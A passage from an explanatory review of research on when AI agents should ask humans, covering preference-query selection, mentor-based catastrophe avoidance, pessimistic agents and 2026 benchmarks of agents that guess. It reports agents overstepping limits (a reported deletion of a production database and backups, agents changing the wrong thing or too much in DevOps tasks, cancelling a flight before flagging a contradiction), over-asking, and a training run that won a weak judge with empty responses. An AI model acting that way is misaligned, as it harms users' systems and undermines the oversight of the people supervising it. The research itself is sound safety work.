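| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did worse than choosing them at random. It spread the questions over the whole corridor, while IDRL concentrated first on clips near the start, then on clips farther along as the robot learned to move. IDRL's reward model was accurate where the decision depended on it, though not necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL also took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the other methods.

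The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. In a simulated driving task, IDRL did only slightly better than choosing questions by information gain about the reward. On eight standard movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average, but it matched the alternatives in some tasks and did worse than random questions in a few. Programs answered all the questions in these experiments, so the results don't show whether people would find IDRL's questions easy to answer.

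### Which differences matter?

IDRL learns what it needs for one environment. An agent that never asked about duplicates would be badly prepared for a drive where deleting them takes so long that it has to choose between that and other work. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function f(R, R′) that measures how similar two reward functions are in their consequences, for example whether they rank the same plans in the same order. The agent then picks the question with the highest

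Σ P(q) × E[f(R, R′) | q]

where R and R′ are two independent draws from the belief it would have after answer q. In other words, it asks the question after which its remaining candidates would agree most.

For the shared drive, let f be 1 if two reward functions lead to the same actions and 0 if they don't. The folder question scores 1, because after a reliable answer all the remaining candidates lead to the same actions. The duplicates question scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, because it leaves the agent as unsure about the folder as before. With a different choice of f, the formula gives ordinary information gain about the reward.

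The designer can also measure similarity in a setting where asking is difficult. Ellis and colleagues had a simulated robot arm ask where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and tested what it learned on a different model of arm. In another experiment, the agent asked about comments from a Reddit forum on pet health and then judged writing in a philosophy forum. In both, the agent learned more from the same number of questions when it chose them by their method than when it chose them for information gain about the reward. The Reddit comments were real, but the preferences came from 50 random weightings of features such as reading ease and sentiment, so the result is little evidence of what readers like.

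### Asking while working

In all of these methods, as in RLHF, the agent learns what people want before it starts the real work. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies an agent that has to ask and work at the same time. The agent faces several slot machines and can see what each one produces, but it never sees how much the person values the result. It can ask her about a machine, but it loses one point each time it asks.

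An agent that explores for a fixed period and then stops always has some chance of missing the best machine, and if it does, it never corrects the mistake. Thompson sampling picks each action with probability equal to its chance of being the best one. An agent using it never asks, for the same reason as with other standard exploration methods, and keeps choosing machines at random forever.

Jeon and Van Roy instead choose actions, at random if necessary, to minimise the ratio

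(expected shortfall from the best action)² / information gained

where the information covers both the machines and the person. A question that costs a point can still have the lowest ratio if it teaches the agent enough, and it loses its appeal once the agent has little left to learn. They proved that the average loss per step eventually shrinks towards zero. With 16 machines their bound is too loose to be useful for the first billion steps or so, but in simulations the loss shrank much faster than that. Agents that explored for 3,200 or even 16,000 steps first still sometimes settled on the wrong machine.

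### Choosing comparisons for language models

Language-model developers face the same choice on a larger scale, since they can generate far more pairs of responses than anyone can compare. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, report that much of the work up to 2025 borrowed its criteria from the statistics of experimental design. Those criteria aim to make the estimated rewards precise, for instance by asking about the pairs with the widest margins of error. Zhao and Jun point out that an estimate can be imprecise and still make it clear which response is better. They score a pair by

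margin of error − |estimated difference in reward|

which is positive only while the better response is still in doubt.

Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the paper's analysis gives about 10,000 labels for the older method, which uses only the margin of error, and about 200 for the paper's own method. The older method needs more labels because it keeps refining all 100 estimates until it has settled the hardest one.

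This favours near-ties, the kind of question Bıyık and colleagues wanted to avoid. The two papers have different goals. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and near-ties take the most answers to settle. An agent that has to act can usually leave them unsettled, because it loses almost nothing by choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal plans. Zhao and Jun report better results than existing methods on real preference datasets, but leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained with it.

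### Why random selection is hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether active selection improves the language model itself. The study used online direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between its own latest responses, without a separate reward model. Other AI systems judged the comparisons. The models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and random and active selection used the same number of labels.

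Active selection gave no consistent advantage. In training for harmlessness with GPT-5-mini as the judge, three models trained on random pairs beat their starting versions more often than those trained on actively selected pairs, by 3 to 19 percentage points. The models trained on actively selected pairs did slightly better on general benchmarks. Each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without.

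Active selection did help when training was prone to collapse. With a safety-specific reward model as judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks under random selection and nothing under active selection. But the three runs behind that average varied so much that a single collapse could explain the loss. In one collapsed run, the model ended up giving only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%, so a high win rate from a weak judge is poor evidence that either method worked.

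Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The first is that the pairs come from the model's current responses, so even a random pair is relevant to how it behaves now. The second is that a pretrained model needs only slight adjustment, which a broad random sample provides. Both are plausible, but the experiments don't isolate either one.

The selection rule may also be to blame. It first picks the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable, then the pairs with the *largest* predicted difference in reward. By the logic of information gain, those pairs are a poor choice, because the model can already predict the answers. One baseline in *CoAct* (2026) does the opposite, picking the pairs where the model's prediction of the better response is least certain. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, so their result doesn't rule out gains from others. But their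 rule wouldn't be worthwhile even if human labels were expensive, because it didn't save any labels.

Random selection works well when most of the available questions are useful. In the corridor tasks many were not, and the robot had only 20 ratings, too few to waste. The shared drive is more like the corridor tasks, because many of the possible questions would be useless. If the drive holds 10,000 folders and the agent is unsure what to do with only five of them, a random question has a one in 2,000 chance of being about one of those five.

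## Can asking for help prevent mistakes that cannot be undone?

The shared drive has no backup, so a deleted folder is gone for good. Most machine learning theory leaves out mistakes like that. The usual guarantee is a limit on regret, which here means the agent's total shortfall from a reference policy while it learns. If regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. An agent can meet this guarantee despite many mistakes, provided it has time to make up for them.

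Some researchers build that condition into their proofs by capping the loss from any single action. Others return the agent to its starting point after each attempt, or assume that it can always get back from wherever it ends up. Still others judge the agent only against what it could still achieve from its current position. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the flaw in this last approach with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that lands in Hell still counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad.

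An agent also cannot just try everything. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment. Such an agent has to keep exploring, so every event it could cause, including its own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible. On the shared drive, it would eventually delete the client archive unless that had become impossible.

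### When one disaster ends everything

Heaven or Hell is easy if someone who knows the answer is willing to help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, turned this into a model. At each of T steps the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a doesn't cause a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product

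μ(x₁, a₁) × μ(x₂, a₂) × … × μ(x_T, a_T)

and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

Occasional risky mistakes barely lower an agent's average chance of avoiding disaster per decision, but they can greatly lower its chance of avoiding disaster altogether, which is the product of those chances. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions about folders and gets 100 wrong, each with a 5% chance of destroying something irreplaceable. Its average shortfall is 0.05% per decision, but its chance of getting through all 10,000 without destroying anything irreplaceable is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the *total* regret to approach zero as the number of decisions grows. They also want the number of questions to grow more slowly than the number of decisions, so that the agent needs help less and less often.

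The agent never sees the payoffs, since in real life people find out whether disaster struck but not how likely it was. It can learn only from what the mentor does, and it needs some way to apply an answer about one folder to another. The model assumes *local generalization*: borrowing the mentor's action from a similar situation x′ costs little. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for some constant L,

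|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

### Why occasional questions aren't enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, the maximum, if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than T. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the agent knows in advance every situation it will face.

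The proof places all situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer about one section therefore doesn't help the agent work out which action is safe in the neighbouring sections.

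With a million situations, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent can only guess there. Each wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and T, because the agent could ask about every section if there were fewer, and the risk from each wrong guess would be too small to add up to a large total if there were many more.

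### Acting in familiar situations, asking in unfamiliar ones

That proof assumes a mentor whose choices can flip arbitrarily from one section to the next. Real mentors are usually more predictable. A colleague might delete every folder older than some cutoff, so the agent would only have to learn the cutoff.

Learning theorists measure this regularity by the VC dimension of a class of policies, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. Cutoff rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff deletes the newer of two folders and keeps the older. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy comes from a known class with finite VC dimension, and situations don't concentrate too heavily in narrow regions, both the agent's regret and its rate of asking go to zero. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, a stricter measure,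 the Littlestone dimension, has to be finite. The same conditions determine whether learning is possible when mistakes *are* recoverable, so the possibility of catastrophe doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder, given local generalization and a mentor.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each candidate policy a weight, and pick one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. At random moments, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
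3. At each step, look for a nearby past situation in which the mentor took the action that the chosen policy recommends. If there is one, act. If there isn't, ask.

The first two steps are a version of a standard method called Hedge, and they limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do. The third limits the damage from each departure, because a wrong action borrowed from a nearby situation loses at most L times the distance between the two situations. The total regret is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by the loss from each, and with the right settings this product goes to zero. The harder part of the proof is showing that the third step doesn't produce too many questions.

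An agent that uses the value of information to decide whether to ask won't ask once it is confident, even if its confidence is misplaced. The third step avoids this problem because the agent still asks if the mentor has never deleted anything like this folder, even when every candidate policy would delete it.

This approach requires the agent to ask a great many questions. In the sharper bound from the 2025 paper, the number of questions grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million decisions take about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten.

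### Doing the job as well as avoiding disaster

The 2024 model measures only how well the agent avoids catastrophe. In their follow-up, Plaut and colleagues also require the agent to earn reward in an environment where some actions permanently rule out others. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. By this measure, an agent that goes to Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven misses almost all the reward the mentor would have earned.

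The new result does not require a new kind of agent. An agent can do worse than the mentor by getting into worse situations or by acting worse in the situations it reaches. Because the agent never observes payoffs, the earlier guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including functions under which, roughly speaking, drifting away from the mentor's path is the catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues use this to show that the reward regret is at most T + 1 times the catastrophe regret, measured as a sum. The catastrophe regret shrinks as T grows, so the average loss of reward per step goes to zero.

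They believe this is the first such guarantee for an unlimited number of situations. Kosoy's earlier result (2019) covers only a finite number, but its agent can outperform a mentor who always acts safely and sometimes acts optimally. The 2025 guarantee is only that the agent will match the mentor.

### Asking permission before changing anything

An agent can also ask the user in advance which side effects she would accept. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the ones it is unsure about alone until the user gives permission.

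Asking the user about every feature would wear her out, so the agent considers asking only about features that its best plan would change under some set of answers. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch across an office. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and sometimes moving a box. The robot never asks about one of the boxes, because no answer would give it a reason to move that box. If it can ask about only a few features, it chooses the set that does best in the worst case, compared with the other sets it could have asked about. A poor choice of questions may leave the robot with a slower route but can't make its plan unsafe, because the final plan changes only what the user has allowed.

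That method starts from at least one plan the agent knows to be safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers what to ask when there is none. Its numerical example fits the shared drive. Suppose the agent can make room for a new project in two ways. Both involve emptying the shared bin, but one also deletes the old folder and the other deletes some videos. The user will allow emptying the bin with probability 50%, and each of the other two steps with probability 60%. If the agent always asks about the step most likely to be allowed, it starts with the folder and needs 2.24 questions on average to find a safe plan or learn that there isn't one. If it starts with the bin, it needs 1.7, because a "no" there rules out both plans.

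### Agents that assume the worst

An agent can ask permission only for effects it foresees. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent designed to avoid disasters that nobody has thought to describe. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world works. It considers only the most probable models, enough of them to make up a fixed share of the total probability, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

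Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking. They also prove that, if it is pessimistic enough, it probably won't cause any event that has never happened before. For example, suppose no one has ever deleted a client archive, and one model matches reality perfectly until someone does, after which it predicts zero reward forever. Until an archive is deleted, no evidence can favor the true model over this one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering it, and under that model deleting the archive is worthless. The argument works for any event that the agent's class of models is rich enough to detect, even if the designers never thought of it.

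This can take extreme pessimism. The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most (1 − s)/w, where s is the share of belief the agent covers and w is the probability it initially gave the trap model. If w is one in a million, s must be 99.999999% to lower this bound to 1%.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect more simply. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −D is possible, where D is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. If it assigns probability p to getting −D forever, its expected reward is at most 1 − (D + 1)p. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward is −1 or lower, so with D = 999, a 0.2% chance of getting −D forever is enough to make it hand over. It also hands over at random, less and less often, to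 learn from several mentors. It eventually matches or beats the best of them almost all the time.

With a large enough D, this agent never causes a given event before a mentor does. The D required doubles with each extra bit in the shortest computer program that can recognise the event, so guarding against simpler disasters takes a smaller D.

Neither pessimistic agent is practical. Cohen and Hutter's agent is intractable except with very simple models, and no computer could run Ebtekar and Cohen's exactly. Both agents also treat harmless novelty like dangerous novelty, so they may rule out achievements beyond every mentor's ability.

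### What if the mentor is unsafe or dishonest?

The guarantees that rely on a mentor ensure only that the agent is about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 10% chance of destroying something irreplaceable over the period, the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues guarantees only that the agent's risk is not much above 10%. They suggest that if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

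With a pessimistic agent, one bad example can remove the protection. Once a colleague has deleted a client archive, Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't delete the next one. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can still refuse after several precedents if D is large enough. They also warn that mentors inherit the results of what the agent and other mentors have already done, so someone who is safe when in charge from the start might not be safe taking over halfway through.

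The mentor only has to avoid carrying out a dangerous plan, not recognise one. A user who approves every request could still be a safe mentor if she would never delete client files herself. "What would you do?" is therefore a better question to ask her than "May I delete this?" The method of Zhang and colleagues would fail with this user because it depends on the permissions being right.

A dishonest mentor does more damage. If a colleague wants the folder gone and tells the agent he would delete it, the agent deletes it. It then treats similar folders as familiar and may delete those without asking. None of these methods checks whether a mentor is telling the truth, and working out whom to trust is a separate problem.

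### What if nobody answers?

Without answers, Zhang and colleagues' agent stays safe but may be unable to finish its task. Guarantees that depend on a mentor no longer hold. If every plan has a worst-case value of zero, a pessimistic agent without a mentor has no reason under its rule to prefer one action to another.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study what an agent can achieve without a mentor if it can safely do nothing. At each step, the agent either abstains, earning zero and learning nothing, or follows an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy works in one familiar situation and that rewards change gradually with distance from that situation.

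If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, caution doesn't help, because the agent can't find out whether acting is good without risking a huge loss. Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only within a trusted region, and only where its experience hasn't shown acting to be harmful. For situations drawn from any fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero. This works only where doing nothing is safe, as with the folder, which can wait until the user returns from holiday. It wouldn't work for a car on a motorway, which can't safely stop making decisions.

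### Can the agent tell what is unfamiliar?

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs something like a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. If the detector flags a familiar situation, the agent only asks an unnecessary question, but if it misses an unfamiliar one, there is no longer a limit on how much harm a mistake can do. The algorithm still limits the number of mistakes, but that is little help if the first one is fatal.

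The pessimistic agents don't measure distance, but they assume that the true world is among their models. Zhang and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the agent knows exactly what its actions will change. If their robot doesn't know that leaving a door open lets the cat out, it can't ask whether letting the cat out is all right.

For the shared drive, a natural measure of distance between folders might use their size, their age and the date anyone last opened them. Two folders could match on all three even though one holds old installers and the other holds the only copy of the client's contracts. If the user has told the agent to delete the installers, the contracts will look familiar to the agent, and it can delete them without asking.

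## Do today's language-model agents ask when they should?

Today's language-model agents often don't ask when they should. In tests published in 2026, agents that lacked information they needed frequently guessed, and one model asked three times as often in one piece of software as in another. Language-model agents usually have no rule for when to ask, unlike the agents in the theorems about irreversible mistakes, whose designers wrote one. Whether a language-model agent asks the user about the old folder depends on habits it acquired in training and on the instructions and tools its developer supplies.

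### Removing information on purpose

To test whether agents ask when they should, researchers take a task that agents can already do, remove something from the instructions, and let the agent question a simulated user, usually another language model that has the full instructions. Comparing success with and without the simulated user shows how much of the lost performance the agent can recover by asking.

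In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this method at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models. They used three types of long task: answering requests with software tools, doing office work in a simulated company, and fixing bugs in real code. A language model divided each task's instructions into goals (what the agent should produce), constraints (the rules and thresholds it should apply), inputs (the files or systems it should use) and context (the background it needs to interpret the request). In the shared-drive example, the instructions could leave out whether the user wants a tidier drive or just more space, how old a folder must be before the agent may delete it, which drive she means, or which projects belong to active clients.

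Deleting a piece of a task doesn't always matter, because an agent may guess it or find it by looking through the files. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents several times on each altered task with no user to ask. They called the gap outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if some runs succeeded and the runs ended differently, and benign if every run succeeded. They discarded alterations that only created a different task. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users, nothing is missing and the agent has no reason to ask. The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

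The simulated user answered only questions about the missing pieces and told the agent to use its own judgement about everything else. On the tool-use tasks, removing two pieces cut every model's success by more than half:

| Model | Full instructions | Two pieces removed | Two pieces removed, but able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
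| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. Three models score 100% in the first column because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those three could do. By asking, Claude Opus 4.5 regained 41.9 of the 61.3 points it had lost when information was missing. No model recovered fully on these tasks, although the simulated user had all the missing information.

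### Too many questions or too few

GPT-5.2 asked something in 97% of its runs on the tool-use tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. To compare how well models used their questions, Pu and colleagues divided each model's rise in success from asking by the number of questions it asked. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions (0.07 points per question) and Sonnet asked 186 (0.17 points per question).

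On the bug-fixing tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two Gemini models asked in 12% of runs or fewer, and their success rates rose by at most 4 percentage points. Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models ask too little.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is stronger. Pu and colleagues did not assign a value to the user's time, so nobody can tell whether GPT-5.2's extra questions were worth asking. Gain per question is an average, so an agent can score well by asking only a few obvious questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question on the office tasks, 0.24, because it asked in only 18% of runs. Its success rose by 4.8 points, compared with 6.5 for GPT-5.2.

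What additional questions bring in matters more, and another of their experiments gives a rough idea of it. They added a sentence or two to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions about how busy its user was, and measured partial credit on the tool-use tasks:

| What the instructions said about the user | Questions asked | Points gained by asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
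| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting for questions | 266 | 25.6 |

Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per question. The next 80 questions added 2.3 points, or about 0.03 each. Sonnet also directed its questions fairly well. It asked about once per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and about once in five runs when the gap was benign and the user was busy.

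Vague wording can do more harm than leaving a detail out. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption when Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with words like "the file", but they sometimes noticed that something was missing when the detail was deleted.

### Guessing at the target

A wrong guess about a file name may only waste time, but some guesses damage systems that other people depend on. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied DevOps, the work of releasing and running software. They built 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. In one 2026 incident they cite, an agent working on a test system at a company called PocketOS reportedly deleted the production database and its backups.

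Ji and colleagues wrote each instruction in 32 versions. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. The agents could act without anyone's approval, and a program compared the system before and after each run to see what had changed. The results cover three models in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools:

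| Harness and model | Asked | Did only what the user intended | Changed the wrong thing or too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent stopped without asking anything, for example after writing a plan. When an agent did act, it changed the wrong thing or too much 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the configuration.

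Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, its developer's own harness, as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex makes asking an obvious option, and they recommend harnesses that offer it. But the model did damage just as often in both harnesses, and it completed fewer tasks correctly in Codex. An agent can ask more often and still not ask when a question would prevent a mistake. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests each of its models in each of its harnesses, which should help to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

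The agents were worst at handling an unclear target. When they acted, they did exactly what the user intended in 67.9% of runs if the instruction named a unique target, but in only 8.6% if the description was vaguest. They asked more as the target became less certain, but they hardly reacted to the stakes, acting in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would spread. In the value-of-information calculation for the folder, doubling the loss from a wrong deletion doubles the value of a perfect answer from 4 points to 8, so an agent that weighs possible losses should ask much more readily when a mistake would do more damage.

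Ji and colleagues tested small or inexpensive models and switched off the approval prompts that many users keep on, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often such accidents happen at work. The insensitivity to stakes is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in all five configurations.

### Do the agents notice that something is missing?

An agent that guesses what the user wants may have considered asking and decided against it, or may not have noticed that anything was missing. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tried to distinguish these cases in deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. To learn what people leave out, they collected queries that three junior researchers had reworded after an unsatisfactory report. The first attempts typically lacked the scope of the question, the precise technical term, or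 the user's preferences about the answer. They then removed such details from benchmark questions and sorted each response by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing the omission.

When all of these details were removed, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two smaller models trained specifically for research, asked in at most 2%. In most runs, the agent showed no sign of noticing that details were missing. Scores for how well the reports met the original need fell by 26% to 65%. For the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the sources supported the claims about as often as before, so the user would get a well-documented report on a somewhat different question.

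In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that ignored the gap in the query, perhaps because agents mainly notice the larger gaps. The test also put agents inclined to ask at a disadvantage, because nobody told them that a query might be incomplete and an agent that asked produced no report.

The widest comparison of models is Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, with 17 models and 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is ready to carry out. The other has a single flaw that should make the agent refuse or ask, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the sound task and holds back on the flawed one. An agent that always asks therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't be expected to exceed 25%. The newest models from three developers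 scored as follows:

| Model | All pairs | Missing detail | Ambiguous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 69.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 60.5% | 33.3% |

Liu and colleagues count refusals as well as questions as passes, so an agent can pass without asking anything useful. Most failures came from the flawed tasks. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly and 59.1% of the flawed ones.

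Some agents recognised the problem only after acting. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. When a flaw became visible only during the task, 74% of the failures involved an agent carrying on after a tool had returned evidence of the flaw. As in the DevOps study, the stakes made little difference. Models held back on 58.5% of flawed tasks that would have changed something and on 61.8% of those that only called for a report.

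By late 2026 all three developers had released stronger models than these, but better performance on tasks doesn't guarantee better judgement about when to stop. From one generation to the next, the Claude models improved at holding back by 13 points and the Gemini models by 22. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at holding back.

### What happens in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as people interrupted, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions.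 The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To collect test results and other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was stuck, slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To clear up a request that was vague or incomplete | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
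| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in eight of the agent's stops was for the kind of gap that the benchmarks create. In nearly a third of interruptions, people were supplying context or corrections, and in some of those cases the agent probably should have asked. The data can't show how many, because nobody recorded what the agent could have known at the time.

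Usage logs contain real requests but no record of what each person wanted, so researchers can't use them to count unnecessary questions or wrong guesses that nobody noticed. Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude plans before it acts, may affect how often it asks. Claude Code's users are also mostly programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works, whereas the owner of a shared drive might not notice a deleted folder for months.

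With simulated users, researchers know exactly what information is missing and can score every question, but the user always has the answer, replies at once and never gets tired of being asked. A real user may have forgotten what is in a folder the agent asks about. She may also have left out a detail because she never thought about it, whereas benchmark designers remove details that somebody had already worked out.

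### Rules for when to ask

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same with their models. It presents this as a complement to permission systems and human oversight. Its stated policy doesn't specify how ambiguous a task must be before Claude should ask, or how that threshold should change with the stakes.

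According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the agent needs the user's permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the directory where it started. These checks depend on the type of action, so they still apply when the model is confidently wrong, whereas clarifying questions depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty.

One weakness of permission checks is that people tire of them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts. The prompts are still useful if the rate is high because the agent mostly proposes sensible actions, but approval means almost nothing if users have stopped reading. Many users turn the prompts off altogether. About 20% of new users' sessions run with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. However, the experienced users interrupt the agent more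 often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they haven't simply stopped supervising.

Anthropic uses this evidence to argue against laws requiring people to approve every action, which would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Ji and colleagues want confirmation to be mandatory for irreversible or far-reaching actions, with a block in the operating system in case the model and the harness both fail. The two positions are compatible, because an agent could rename files freely but still need permission to delete the only copy of a file.

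### Training a model to ask

Telling a model to ask when necessary doesn't work well, at least with small models. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. One question was about the amount of an "operating loss carryforward" when the table listed figures for both 2018 and 2019. When the prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. After further training on example dialogues with clarifying questions, the model gave better answers but never asked for clarification.

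Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for asking useful questions and for asking at the right time:

1. The model makes five attempts at each question. In each attempt it can ask up to three clarifying questions, which GPT-4o answers in the role of the user.
2. The final answer earns between 0 and 1 point for how closely its words match the correct answer.
3. Each clarifying question earns a reward for how much the reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply and once with the reply blanked out. The reward is 0.3 times

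   log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply)

   with the difference kept between −0.5 and 2.
4. The whole attempt earns 0.3 points if the question was ambiguous and the model asked. It loses 0.3 if the question was ambiguous and the model didn't ask, or if the question was clear and it did. Answering a clear question directly earns nothing extra.
5. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average for that question. The reward from step 3 applies only to the clarifying question itself.

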